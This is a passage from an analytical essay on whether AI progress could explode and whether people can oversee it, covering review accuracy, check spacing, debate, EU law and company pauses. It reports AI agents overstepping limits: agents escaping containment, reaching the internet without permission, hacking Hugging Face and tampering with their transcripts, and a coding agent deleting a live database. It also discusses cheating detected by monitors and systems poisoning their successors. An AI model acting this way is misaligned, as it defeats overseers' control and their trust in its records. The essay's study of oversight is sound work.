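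Most of the uncertainty is about how quickly efficiency improves. One of his sources implies that the computing power needed to reach a fixed score on a set of science questions falls about threefold a year. Another finds that improvements that work equally well at any scale raised efficiency only 2.6-fold in total between 2012 and 2023. None of the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency progress produced an intelligence explosion, compared with 85% of the fifth with the fastest.

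The capability condition is also less certain to hold than a value of 3.45 implies. To estimate how much research consists of long tasks, Tadepalli fits a curve to just 15 tasks of more than four hours. At the bottom of his range for that curve, the 3.45 falls to about 1.4. If σ is also 0, it falls to about 0.5 and the condition fails. Unlike most research, METR's tasks also have a clear scope and automatic scoring.

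The model leaves out the computing power that researchers need for experiments, which may be the biggest obstacle to an explosion. It also leaves out some things that could make an explosion more likely. It can't represent full automation, and an AI with better judgement than any human researcher about which ideas to pursue would count only as more efficient.

### Uneven progress inside one company

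Tadepalli measures an AI's capability by task length, assuming that it can do every task up to a certain length and none beyond it. Figures OpenAI published in November 2026 suggest that the kind of task also matters a great deal. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measures how much coding agents speed up the company's own research. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that the agents completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours. They succeeded at 79% of the checks on training runs, but at only 25% of tasks that involved writing the code that serves finished models to users.

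These differences greatly affect how much time AI saves. Suppose a researcher gives an AI 100 three-hour tasks, takes 45 minutes to check each result, and redoes the failures herself. Without AI, the tasks would take her 300 hours.

| Success rate | Hours checking | Hours redoing | Hours saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 79% | 75 | 63 | 162 |
| 46% | 75 | 162 | 63 |
| 25% | 75 | 225 | 0 |

In this example, AI more than doubles her speed at monitoring training but doesn't help with serving code. Quicker checks and fewer failures would each improve all three results. The overall success rate doubled in seven months, from 23% in March 2026.

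The weakness in serving code matters more than that code's share of the work, because the code helps determine how much work a company gets out of each computer. Efficiency is the tighter limit in most of Tadepalli's simulations. The figures also cover only tasks that researchers chose to hand over. If researchers kept the hardest tasks, the success rate across all research would be lower.

### Domains with slow or noisy feedback

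An explosion in AI research could still leave other domains behind, as Richards expects. Feedback is quick in AI research but slow in fields such as biology. Chan and colleagues note that feedback in those fields may also be noisier or more expensive.

Noise can be as great an obstacle as delay. Suppose a doctor wants to know whether a new treatment helps 52% of patients when the old one helps 50%. By the usual statistical standards, she needs nearly 10,000 patients in each group to have a good chance of detecting the difference. Thinking faster wouldn't let an AI use fewer patients. But if it finds a treatment that helps 60%, about 390 patients in each group are enough. Better ideas can therefore reduce the feedback an AI needs in a domain, which supports Yudkowsky's point that a learner may need some experience but not much.

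Poor feedback can also misdirect self-improvement. Liu and colleagues report that models sometimes make their work worse when they try to correct it without outside evidence, but that reliable information about errors can help. They warn that errors may accumulate over repeated rounds if a system's tests don't match its real goals. For example, if a programming AI keeps improving a diagnostic system using a bad test of diagnosis, the resulting system may do well only on that test.

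The results of general models in physics and protein design are some evidence that gains carry over. But calculations in physics have definite answers, and people still had to make the proteins in a laboratory to find out which worked. Chan and colleagues accept that even an AI that beats people at everything might not speed up technology much, because experiments, supply chains for specialised materials and regulation take time. Most likely, AI research speeds up first, and other domains follow at a pace that depends partly on how quickly people or machines can test ideas in them.

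### Could many specialised systems explode together?

Richards and Chollet both argue against the idea of a single AI that gets better at everything. An explosion could also involve many AI systems that do different parts of the work. Eric Drexler described this possibility in 2019 as a set of AI services, each with a limited job. Some of these services would design and test new ones. James Evans, Benjamin Bratton and Blaise Agüera y Arcas (2026) expect an explosion to come from many interacting agents rather than one enormous mind.

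Tadepalli's model applies here unchanged because it counts a task as automated if AI can do it, whether one system does all such tasks or a thousand systems share them. Suppose one system can do 50 of the laboratory's 100 tasks and another can do 40 different ones. With σ at 0.61, the first alone would allow at most six times the original output, and the second alone about four times. Together they leave people with only ten tasks and raise the ceiling to 370 times, even though neither system can do more than half of the tasks.

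Coordination could take away much of this gain. If people had to do enough extra work fitting the two systems' results together to raise the human-only share from 10% to 20%, the ceiling would fall from 370 to about 60. Yudkowsky illustrates how badly groups can combine their abilities with one game of chess in which Garry Kasparov beat a team of thousands of people, who discussed their moves in an online forum and were led by four chess masters. Yudkowsky blames this partly on how slowly people communicate through speech. AI systems can exchange far more information than people can, but developers have to test whether they use it well.

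Yudkowsky thinks it makes little practical difference whether an AI is one agent or a hundred, if from the outside it seems to pursue its goals coherently. He is right about the speed of an intelligence explosion. The number of agents matters more for control, because people may be able to switch off one service in a group and leave the others running.

### Is narrow skill enough for severe harm?

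Chan and colleagues suggest that AI might become superhuman in a few domains, such as mathematics and hacking, long before it is superhuman in general. They think this could give society more time to respond. That delay would be less reassuring if one of those domains were dangerous by itself.

The main example is biology. AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, whereas people have to manufacture, distribute and administer a vaccine. An AI that is equally good at designing both could therefore help an attacker more than a defender. In computer security, attack and defence both happen mostly in software, so defenders have a better chance of keeping up.

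Richards doubts that an AI specialised in programming could also manipulate people well enough to escape their control. The commenter who answered him on self-improvement replies that the AI might not have to, because it could break into poorly monitored computers and run copies of itself there. That would take some knowledge of people, but much less than manipulating them. An incident involving about 1,200 OpenAI agents makes this easier to imagine. The agents were supposed to work separately on security tests, but they coordinated through a makeshift message board, got onto the internet without permission and hacked into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. They ran on general models, so the incident doesn't show what a pure specialist could do, but the break-in didn't depend on skill in medicine, law or driving.

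Yudkowsky makes a stronger claim for a single skill, suggesting that an AI able to design proteins for any purpose could build its own biological machinery and stop depending on the human economy. But someone also has to make the proteins, test them and fix the ones that fail, and most of OpenAI's designs failed in its main laboratory test. An AI that tried to do without people would need many skills besides design.

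But a narrow system that works with people doesn't need those skills, because the people can supply them. For example, a person with a laboratory and bad intentions might lack only the one skill that a specialised AI provides.

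## What must people oversee if every system fails in some domains?

If the argument from limits is right about machines, every AI system will keep failing in some domains and progress will never explode. People would then have to find out where each system fails, notice when it is being used there, and decide those cases themselves. For example, a hospital might learn from testing that its X-ray program misreads the lungs of small children. Someone, or another program, would then have to flag each small child's X-ray, and a radiologist would have to read it instead.

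In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) use the term "handover" for when a person takes over because the AI has failed or reached the limit of its competence. They consider it the least demanding form of effective oversight. Error detection is harder because the overseer has to spot bad output while the AI is still working. The hardest is synergy, in which people overrule the AI when it is wrong and trust it when it is right, so that the two together do better than either alone.

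Handing children's X-rays from a program to a radiologist helps only if the radiologist reads them better than the program does. People fail in some domains too, and even if every system fails in some domains, it doesn't follow that people fail in different ones.

### Finding where a system stops working

Developers usually look for a system's limits by testing it on cases with known answers. Suppose a police force tests a program that reads number plates, and it gets 300 out of 300 right. Its true error rate could still be 1%, because a program with that error rate would pass the same test about one time in twenty. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below one in 10,000, the force would need about 30,000 plates without a mistake. It may be able to run a test that large for one task, but a general model that also summarises witness statements, translates interviews and sorts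 emergency calls needs a separate test for each.

Relins and Birks (2026), in *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing*, think cost is not the main problem. Developers of a number-plate reader must decide what counts as a correct answer before they can build it, and they can then test it against that standard. A general model can summarise a witness statement from a written instruction alone, and there is no agreed standard for a good summary, which can mislead even if every fact in it is true. Relins and Birks therefore recommend that police forces prefer narrow tools where they can build them, and stop using general models in operations until researchers have worked out how to test them for police work. This reasoning favours narrow tools even if general models perform just as well.

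They would apply the same caution to any tool that uses a general model at any step, however narrow its job looks. That seems too strict, since a police force can measure errors in reading number plates the same way whichever model reads the plates. Their argument is much stronger for open-ended writing.

Alignment training, which is meant to make a model act as its developers intend, can also work in some situations and fail in others. In *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026), Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic describe experiments on older versions of the company's model, Claude. When they trained a model on cases like those in a test of misbehaviour, its score on that test improved but its results in separate audits did not. Training a model to advise people on ethical dilemmas generalised much better, and cut the model's own misbehaviour on one test of fictional dilemmas to about zero.

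Alignment training can generalise, but developers can't count on it. Jack Lindsey, in the December 2026 update on the Anthropic interpretability team's priorities, wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. A model that behaves well when it answers customers may not do so when it manages a company's servers. Overseers have to test it in both jobs, with tests that don't resemble its training.

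### Why a system's own record isn't enough

Once a system is in use, someone has to notice when it goes wrong. Li and colleagues show why even a perfect reader can miss errors by reading only what the system wrote and did. In their example, a paper cites another paper, giving authors, a title, a journal and a year that all look normal. The text is the same whether or not the cited paper exists, so a monitor that reads only the page must give the same verdict in both cases, and is wrong in one of them. Adding more monitors doesn't help if they all read the same page.

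To settle the question, a checker needs reference information, trusted facts or standards from outside the system's own record. Here that means searching the published literature. Li and colleagues cite an audit that found about one in 277 biomedical papers in early 2026 cited a work that doesn't exist.

The same thing can happen to an agent that takes actions. Suppose a company tells a coding agent to update its payroll service, which the agent reaches through a network alias. If someone has pointed the alias at the billing service, and that service responds as the payroll service would, the agent's log will look correct even though the agent updated the wrong service.

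People who read only the record do no better. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) describes an appeal in which a lawyer had cited non-existent cases without noticing, and the trial court had relied on them in its order. Peer reviewers at leading conferences have also missed invented references in papers.

The proof applies only where a right case and a wrong one can leave identical records. It doesn't apply to a column of figures that doesn't add up, because the error is visible on the page. A monitor can also learn that some kinds of citation are often false and flag them. The argument shows that some checks need outside information, but not that a human has to make them, since a program can search a library catalogue as well as a person can.

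Li and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can decide, for every possible system, whether it will keep to its goal for ever. Like Majumdar's result on certifying generality, this covers an unlimited range of systems, but it also covers an unlimited future. In their model, a simulation can determine whether a system keeps to its goal for any fixed number of steps. A more practical reason to keep checking a system during use is that the cases it meets may come to differ from those it was tested on.

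### How far apart can the checks be?

Li and colleagues give a rule for spacing checks on a long task. Suppose a coding agent works in steps, each of which it gets right with probability at least p if all the earlier steps were right. The chance that it gets L steps in a row right is then at least pᴸ. If the developer wants that guarantee to be at least τ for each stretch between checks, the longest stretch she can allow is

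L\* = ln τ / ln p, rounded down.

If each step is 95% reliable and the target is at least a 50% chance of no errors between human checks, the system can run at most 13 steps between checks, because 0.95¹³ is 51.3% and 0.95¹⁴ is 48.8%. This limit changes quickly with both the reliability of each step and the target.

| Reliability of each step | Steps between checks, 50% target | Steps between checks, 90% target |
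|---|---|---|
| 95% | 13 | 2 |
| 99% | 68 | 10 |
| 99.9% | 692 | 105 |

A task of 100 steps with checks at most 13 steps apart needs eight checks, including one at the end. Each stretch contains an error at most 48.7% of the time. If a check repairs 99% of errors, it leaves something wrong at most 0.487% of the time. The chance that at least one of the eight checks fails to put things right is then at most

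1 − (1 − 0.00487)⁸ = 3.8%.

Without any checks, the guarantee that all 100 steps are right would be only 0.6%.

Oddly, one check at the end gives a lower figure. The work almost certainly contains an error by then, but a check that repairs 99% of errors would leave it wrong less than 1% of the time. Li and colleagues point out that the two figures can't be used to tell which schedule is better, because the 3.8% includes failures that a later check might repair. The single check also has to repair everything that has gone wrong over 100 steps, and some damage can't be repaired. In 2025 a coding agent made by the company Replit deleted a customer's live database during a period when it wasn't supposed to change anything, and a check an hour later would have been useless. So developers need a check before any action that can't be undone, regardless of where the formula would put it.

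METR's measurements of the length of task an AI can complete may be a poor basis for deciding how far apart to space human checks. METR estimated that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, had an 80% chance of completing tasks that take a skilled human about 20 minutes, and a 50% chance for tasks that take about 55 minutes. Zhu and Cai warn that such figures don't show how long an agent can safely run unattended, because the test tasks are cleaner than real ones.

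The result depends heavily on how good the checks are. If each check repaired only half of the errors instead of 99%, the limit of 3.8% would rise to 89%. The rule also assumes that a check never spoils correct work.

### Can people catch the errors?

Human reviewers do sometimes spoil correct work. Suppose an AI system answers 10,000 questions and gets 5% of them wrong, which is 500. A reviewer catches and corrects half of those errors, but she also overturns 3% of the 9,500 correct answers, which is 285. That leaves 250 + 285 = 535 wrong answers, or 5.35%, so her work has made the results slightly worse. In general, review reduces the number of errors only if

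e × c > (1 − e) × f,

where e is the AI's error rate, c is the share of errors the reviewer puts right, and f is the share of correct answers she spoils. In this example she has to spoil fewer than 2.6% of the correct answers to do any good. If the AI's error rate fell to 1%, she would have to spoil fewer than about 0.5%. A reviewer who was useful last year can therefore do harm this year without getting any worse at her job.

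This treats all mistakes as equally serious. A reviewer who wrongly stops a safe command may waste a minute, but a dangerous command she lets through could destroy a year's records. Frequent false alarms would therefore be acceptable, provided she catches the dangerous commands.

The evidence on whether people can catch an AI system's dangerous actions is discouraging. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a study of 1,053 paid testers who used Claude Code, a coding agent that can ask for permission before it acts. Once in each session, the researchers replaced the text of a permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after fifty or more requests. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands.

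The testers would also have added little to the automated check, since they stopped only six of the 116 dangerous commands it let through. People can make up for a machine's failures only if they are good at catching what it misses.

Anthropic was arguing for replacing these requests with its own automated check, and the testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than real users. But real users approve 97% of such requests. Most of the requests are probably safe, though many users may be clicking without reading. The same users reject 39% of the plans Claude shows them before starting work. They may reject plans because they want something different, but the contrast suggests people pay more attention to a few large decisions than to hundreds of small ones. Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

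Even experts can miss many of an AI's errors. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Biro and colleagues, in which doctors reviewing AI-drafted messages to patients caught between a quarter and a third of the errors that the researchers had planted. In an older experiment described in *Augmentation or erosion?*, 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced readers and from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced ones. The suggestions were wrong in 12 of the last 40 cases, so the readers had many chances to become suspicious.

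Better displays don't always make reviewers more accurate. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of people checking the work of AI agents. With an ordinary list of the agent's steps, people missed small errors that had large effects. The researchers then designed a display that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster with it and felt more confident, but they were not meaningfully more accurate. The extra confidence could make reviewers less careful.

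Some reviewers do much better. According to *For the record*, a review of automated note-taking in medicine, human review cut the rate of clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) tested an assistant that points reviewers to the relevant passages when they check whether a creditor's papers meet the requirements for winning an uncontested case. With the assistant, reviewers' accuracy rose by 5.3 percentage points, and they spent over a quarter less time on each requirement.

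These successes fit Li and colleagues' point about reference information. A doctor who corrects a note may remember what she or the patient said, and a court reviewer can follow a citation to the original document, so both can compare the AI's work with something outside it. Someone facing her fiftieth permission request often has little besides the request itself. The studies differ in many other ways, so this is only a plausible explanation, but it suggests that giving reviewers better evidence may help more than telling them to concentrate.

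### Does checking mean redoing the work?

Relins and Birks argue that a general model often can't save any effort if a person has to review its work. A detective might use a narrow tool to find that two photographs probably show the same man. She can then add what she knows, for instance that the man was in prison at the time, without repeating the comparison. But a general model that writes an analysis of the whole case is doing her own job. To find a mistake in it, she has to either know the correct analysis already, in which case she didn't need the model, or work it out herself, which is the work the model was supposed to save.

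For some work this is clearly wrong, because checking an answer can be much easier than finding it. Most people would need a while to find two numbers that multiply to 8,051, but they can quickly confirm that 83 × 97 works. Computer programs can check a mathematical proof that took decades to find. Similarly, the court assistant saved time because reading a passage is quicker than searching a file for it.

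Relins and Birks make a stronger argument about omissions. *From Process to Evidence* (2026), which discusses AI in legal work, points out that a lawyer can check whether a cited case exists, but nothing in a draft shows that it left out a case it should have cited. She can find the omission only by redoing the research.

AI reviewers have the same weakness. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to several AI systems. The best system caught 71 errors and the worst caught 30. Together they caught 93, so different systems miss different errors, and running several is well worth it. But the seven they all missed were omissions, where Litvak had deleted information from the paper. He didn't count false alarms, which would probably also increase with the number of systems.

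People may usefully complement AI judges in catching omissions. The doctors in Biro's study caught omissions about as often as other errors, although they missed most of both. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* compares these doctors with AI judges, which were worse at catching omissions than other errors, but notes that the two studies used different tasks.

An organisation can also redo only some of the work. Suppose a police force produces 20,000 AI summaries of witness statements a year, and officers rewrite a random 400 from scratch. If 20 of those 400 AI summaries lack an important fact, the force can estimate that about 5% of all its AI summaries do, give or take two percentage points. This takes 2% of the labour of writing every summary by hand. Gaube and colleagues call this level of work systemic oversight because it involves looking for patterns across many cases and leads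 to changes in the system.

But sampling doesn't help a witness whose summary was wrong and wasn't among the 400 sampled. It also works poorly for a lawyer, who is responsible for each document she files. In those cases someone has to check each document against its sources, so the savings may be small.

### Deciding the cases outside the range

Even when a system recognises its limits and hands a case over, the person who receives it needs the skill to decide it. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called it an irony of automation that operators get less practice as machines do more, yet are left with the hardest cases. A radiologist who used to read fifty X-rays a day might now see only the two that the program can't handle. Over 200 working days, the radiologist would read 400 X-rays instead of 10,000, hardly any of them normal.

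Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that AI agents make this worse, because the person using an agent is usually also supposed to oversee it. They review evidence that people who rely on AI think less critically and lose skills they need to catch its mistakes. Newcomers may never acquire those skills. Mitchell and colleagues want developers to build deliberate pauses into their products, and employers to rotate reviewers and set aside time to practise. Much of the evidence on AI agents is still early, but the problem is well established in older forms of automation.

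The hospital could deal with part of it by having radiologists read a random sample of ordinary X-rays without seeing the program's answers. This would keep them in practice and show how often the program is wrong.

Practice doesn't help if people have too little time to act. A car can't usefully hand control to a passenger half a second before a crash, so Li and colleagues recommend automatic safeguards for events too fast for people to handle. Zhu and Cai would let an AI system take on more consequential actions only where there is evidence that failures will be detected and that someone can recover from them safely. A person in charge who lacks the information, time or power to intervene is mainly there to take the blame.

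### What EU law requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, overseers must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, watch for unexpected behaviour, and interpret its output correctly. They must also be able to disregard or reverse that output, and to stop the system safely. When a system identifies someone remotely from their face or other physical features, two competent people must separately confirm the match before anyone acts on it, although governments can make exceptions for policing, border control and asylum.

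These duties are already in the statute book but don't apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026 for most high-risk uses. In July 2026 the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them, partly because the technical standards that companies need were late. The law firm Steptoe confirms that the delay covers the part of the Act that contains Article 14. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) timeline, which it updated in October 2026, the new dates are:

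| Kind of high-risk system | Article 14 applies from |
|---|---|
| Stand-alone systems, such as those used in hiring, education, credit, policing and critical infrastructure | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices and machinery | 2 August 2028 |

Article 14 also requires makers to enable overseers to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output, but awareness may not be enough. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the Act's focus on makers doesn't adequately address how design and working conditions cause the bias. Claude Code's testers caught fewer dangerous commands as requests accumulated, and an employer who wants to prevent that has to reduce the number of decisions each person makes in a day.

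The article requires oversight to be effective but sets no minimum share of errors that reviewers must catch. Technical standards could fill some of that gap, but by October 2026 only one of the standards for high-risk systems had been published, and it covers how companies manage quality. The rest were still in development.

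## What oversight would an intelligence explosion call for, and could people provide it?

Handing hard cases to a person works only if the person has time for them. A radiologist can spend as long as necessary on a small child's X-ray. In an intelligence explosion, people would have to decide whether to train and use each new system while work on its successor was already under way. The systems would also soon be better than their overseers at much of the work under review.

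### Less time for each decision

Suppose a laboratory takes 180 working days to build a new AI system, and each later system takes half as long as the last because its predecessor does more of the work. Ten people oversee the process, and each generation raises 200 decisions that deserve a person's attention, such as whether to let the system choose its successor's training data. In the first generation, they can spend an average of nine person-days on each decision. In the fifth, which takes about 11 days, they have just over half a person-day, and in the eighth about half an hour of one person's time.

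The laboratory could not hire reviewers fast enough to keep up with automated research. Chan and colleagues calculate that once AI does all AI research, even today's rate of efficiency gains would expand the automated workforce 100-fold within months or years. The number of researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow that much.

A government could instead require people to review every new system for a fixed period, such as 14 days, before it can help build the next.

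| Generation | Days to build | Days including review |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 180 | 194 |
| 2 | 90 | 104 |
| 3 | 45 | 59 |
| 4 | 22.5 | 36.5 |
| 5 | 11.25 | 25.25 |
| 10 | 0.35 | 14.35 |

From the fifth generation on, the 14-day review takes longer than building the system. Infinitely many generations would fit into 360 days without the review, but with it the tenth system is ready after about 500 days, and each later one takes at least another 14. Ord showed that growth can't reach infinity at a definite date if generations have a minimum length. But growth could still be fast, because about 26 generations of 14 days fit into a year. If each made AI 10% more efficient, the gain over a year would be 12-fold, and if each doubled efficiency, it would be 67 million-fold. A fixed review period therefore limits how explosive growth can be, but doesn't stop it.

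Review also gets harder if each generation improves by more than the last, because reviewers have the same 14 days to understand a bigger change. Ord mentions restrictions that would address this more directly, including limits on how much capability can rise in a month and compulsory pauses at set capability levels. He also warns that large jumps between releases would take away society's chance to learn from the harms of moderately powerful systems.

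Any such rule has to define what counts as a new system, since developers improve their models continuously. One answer, proposed in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026), is for the developer to send an auditor a hash, a short fingerprint of the model's exact settings, and then use that version only for safety testing until a set number of days has passed. The wait might start at 10 days and rise to 90, because some problems in more capable models, such as those that appear only in long tasks or large groups of agents, take longer to find. Safe review may therefore take longer even as development speeds up.

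The developer could keep training the model during the wait. Blocking training too would give companies a reason to submit fewer versions, and better training methods would accumulate unused, which could produce a larger jump later.

### Errors that pass from one generation to the next

When AI helps to build its successor, a mistake in one system can accidentally be passed on to all the later ones. For example, if a system writes an honesty test that misses one kind of deception, its successor could pass the test while still deceiving in that way, then write the next test with the same gap. Chan and colleagues also worry that misaligned systems, which pursue aims their developers didn't intend, might deliberately "poison" the development of their successors.

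Suppose each new generation has a 5% chance of introducing a serious flaw that the reviewers miss and that later systems inherit. With two generations a year, the chance of at least one such flaw is about 10%. With 26 generations a year it is

1 − 0.95²⁶ = 74%.

To bring that back down to 10%, the reviewers could let a flaw through in no more than 0.4% of generations. They would have to become about twelve times more reliable while having far less time. This calculation assumes nobody ever finds an old flaw. A later, more capable system might find one, but the reviewers can't count on a system that has inherited the flaw to report it.

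Containing a system while people test it is another safeguard that can fail. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 escaped the environment meant to contain them. They also tried to tamper with their transcripts, which overseers would have relied on to find out what had happened.

### Supervising systems more able than their supervisors

More time won't help a reviewer who can't understand the work. Chan and colleagues expect people to lose the expertise to find and fix problems as they do less of the research. Software can still check a mathematical proof, but no program can confirm that a change in training has left a model as honest as before.

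One possible solution is to use AI to help judge AI. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, proposed the best-known method in *AI safety via debate* (2018). Two AI systems argue for opposite answers, a less able judge picks the winner, and training rewards the system that wins. The method relies on lies being harder to defend than to expose.

Suppose an accountant has to rule on the total of a 1,024-page ledger but has time to add up only one page. One AI says the total is right and the other says it is too high. The challenger asks the first AI for a subtotal for each half of the ledger. If the total is wrong, at least one subtotal must be wrong too, so the challenger picks a half with a wrong subtotal and asks for it to be divided again. After ten rounds the two AIs are arguing about a single page, and the accountant adds it up.

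Irving and his co-authors compared debate with a single unchallenged argument. If one AI presents its case unopposed, a judge with limited time can settle only questions whose answers have a proof short enough for her to check. With two perfect debaters, she can settle any question in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory, however long it takes. Computer scientists believe this class is much larger than the set of questions with short proofs.

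But real debaters aren't perfect. A dishonest one may give an argument with thousands of steps, knowing that one must be wrong but that nobody can tell which, so an honest opponent can't show the judge the mistake. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) proposes a form of debate in which the honest side can win using about as much computation as the dishonest side. The proof assumes the argument is stable, which roughly means that small errors in judging how likely each step is to be true don't change the conclusion. Many arguments about whether an AI system is safe may not have that property.

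Experiments with human judges have been fairly encouraging. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan and colleagues asked people about stories they hadn't read. The judges got 60% of the answers right unaided and 88% after following a debate between two AI systems that had the text. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman and colleagues, 2025) found that people judged disputed claims about Covid-19 about 10% more accurately when two AI advisers argued opposite sides than when they had a single adviser. In the first study, the debaters' main advantage was having the text, but in an intelligence explosion the debaters could also reason better than the overseers.

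*Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) uses games between language models to estimate how well oversight would work if a trusted system checked a somewhat stronger one, which then checked the next. With a total ability gap of 400 chess-style rating points, or ten-to-one odds, the estimated chance that oversight succeeds was 52% in debate, 14% in a game of spotting a liar, and 10% in finding a security hole that another model had planted in a program. The chances fell further for larger gaps. These estimates come from simple games, so the exact figures may not carry over to a laboratory, but a method that works about half the time at best is a poor basis for overseeing 26 generations in a row.

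AI-assisted review has done better on narrower jobs. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (2025), Baker and colleagues at OpenAI used a weaker model to detect cheating by a stronger one on programming tasks. The weaker model caught 60% of systematic cheating from the stronger model's actions alone, and 95% when it also had access to the stronger model's written reasoning. In Anthropic's 2026 study, Claude Code's automated check stopped far more dangerous commands than the human testers did.

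AI may also find better methods of supervision. Chan and colleagues cite an April 2026 study in which AI systems, working by themselves, beat human experts at the safety research problem of training a strong model using a weaker model's imperfect judgements. But progress on that problem can be measured clearly, which isn't true of much safety research. Chan and colleagues still think that how to use AI reliably for oversight is an unsolved problem, and they report that recent generations of AI systems have become harder to oversee.

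People could probably supervise systems somewhat more able than themselves on work that divides into checkable pieces. The evidence doesn't show that they could supervise much more able systems on open-ended research, especially with only a few minutes for each decision. But people can make some decisions in advance, such as how long a company must wait, what evidence it must produce and who can order it to stop.

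### What Chan and colleagues propose

Chan and colleagues argue that governments must prepare before an explosion starts, because normal policymaking would be too slow once it was under way. Their proposals fall under visibility, steering and preparation.

Outsiders first need to know what AI companies are doing, because companies use their most advanced systems internally before anyone else sees them. Chan and colleagues suggest that companies report standard figures to governments and independent auditors, such as the share of research contributions that AI produces and how fast software efficiency is improving. The reports would also cover how companies oversee these systems, where they use them in important research decisions, and any incidents. Data on how companies divide their spending among staff, experiments and AI labour would help to settle whether progress can accelerate, since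 current estimates of r rely on rough substitutes for such data. Governments could go further and station outside inspectors at the companies, as America's nuclear regulator does at power stations.

Steering includes conditions that a company must meet before it expands automated research, such as reliable monitoring or a limit on how far capabilities can rise in a given period. Chan and colleagues also want some tests to run on isolated networks, and data centres to have procedures for pausing particular research jobs. Governments could use prizes, tax incentives or computing power to direct AI towards safety research and neglected diseases. To reduce the risk of war, countries could share incident reports and develop ways to verify that rivals are keeping to an agreement.

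Preparation involves everyone outside the companies. Governments would draw up emergency plans for mass unemployment or a loss of control over AI, and fund medical defences against engineered diseases. Chan and colleagues also want citizens to have timely access to AI that helps them detect and contest the state's unlawful uses of AI.

These measures mostly avoid asking people to judge each piece of AI research, so they are more realistic than a promise that a person will check everything. Some still depend on such judgement indirectly. For example, an inspector deciding whether a company's monitoring is reliable needs to know whether it would catch a system more able than the inspector.

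### What the companies have done

Many people who build these systems want a way to slow down. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI development. It notes that each company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone.

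Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reports that OpenAI paused frontier training in August and moved resources to safety. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* attributes the slowdown to the Hugging Face incident and to early evidence that its next model, Astra, might reach the company's highest category of hacking ability.

A second pause, from 20 September to 1 October, followed another escape from a restricted training environment. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* reports that the mechanism for stopping the model failed. OpenAI has since built a new one. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), the company now trains models without an internet connection and can stop a research job's output within 35 seconds of an order. A fast halt is useful only if the problem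 is noticed in time, so it matters that monitoring software also stops the job automatically if it detects that a model has reached the internet.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* also argues that companies should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. It treats full safety cases, like those in aviation, as an aspiration. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, objects that nobody yet knows how to show convincingly that a dangerously capable model is safe, and that auditors under pressure to let training continue might approve weak arguments. Companies would then carry on as before, but with official approval.

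Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive and a co-author of the original debate proposal, announced in November that the company had delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that the company mainly wanted time to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment, and that no security incident prompted the delay. As an experiment, Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it in research to make future models more capable.

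*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes that the law require a longer wait, along with risk assessments, outside testing, and evaluators inside companies with roughly the access of an employee. The wait would be 60 to 90 days at first, and a government agency could extend it. Amodei calls it "a control rod", after the part of a nuclear reactor that keeps the reaction from running away.

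The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has estimated how much delay these waits would cause. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) gives the group's median estimates for two milestones. Gould and Bostock (2026) used the group's model to estimate the delay to superintelligence in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, so the two sets of figures aren't independent.

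| Waiting period | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all office work | Delay to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 2 weeks | 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 days | about 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days |

Lifland's figures in the second row are for a wait of 60 to 90 days. All his estimates for waiting periods assume the rule stays in force throughout, and come from the middle of very wide ranges. In the group's model, the effect of Anthropic's six-week training delay is only two or three days, which Lifland thinks is slightly too low.

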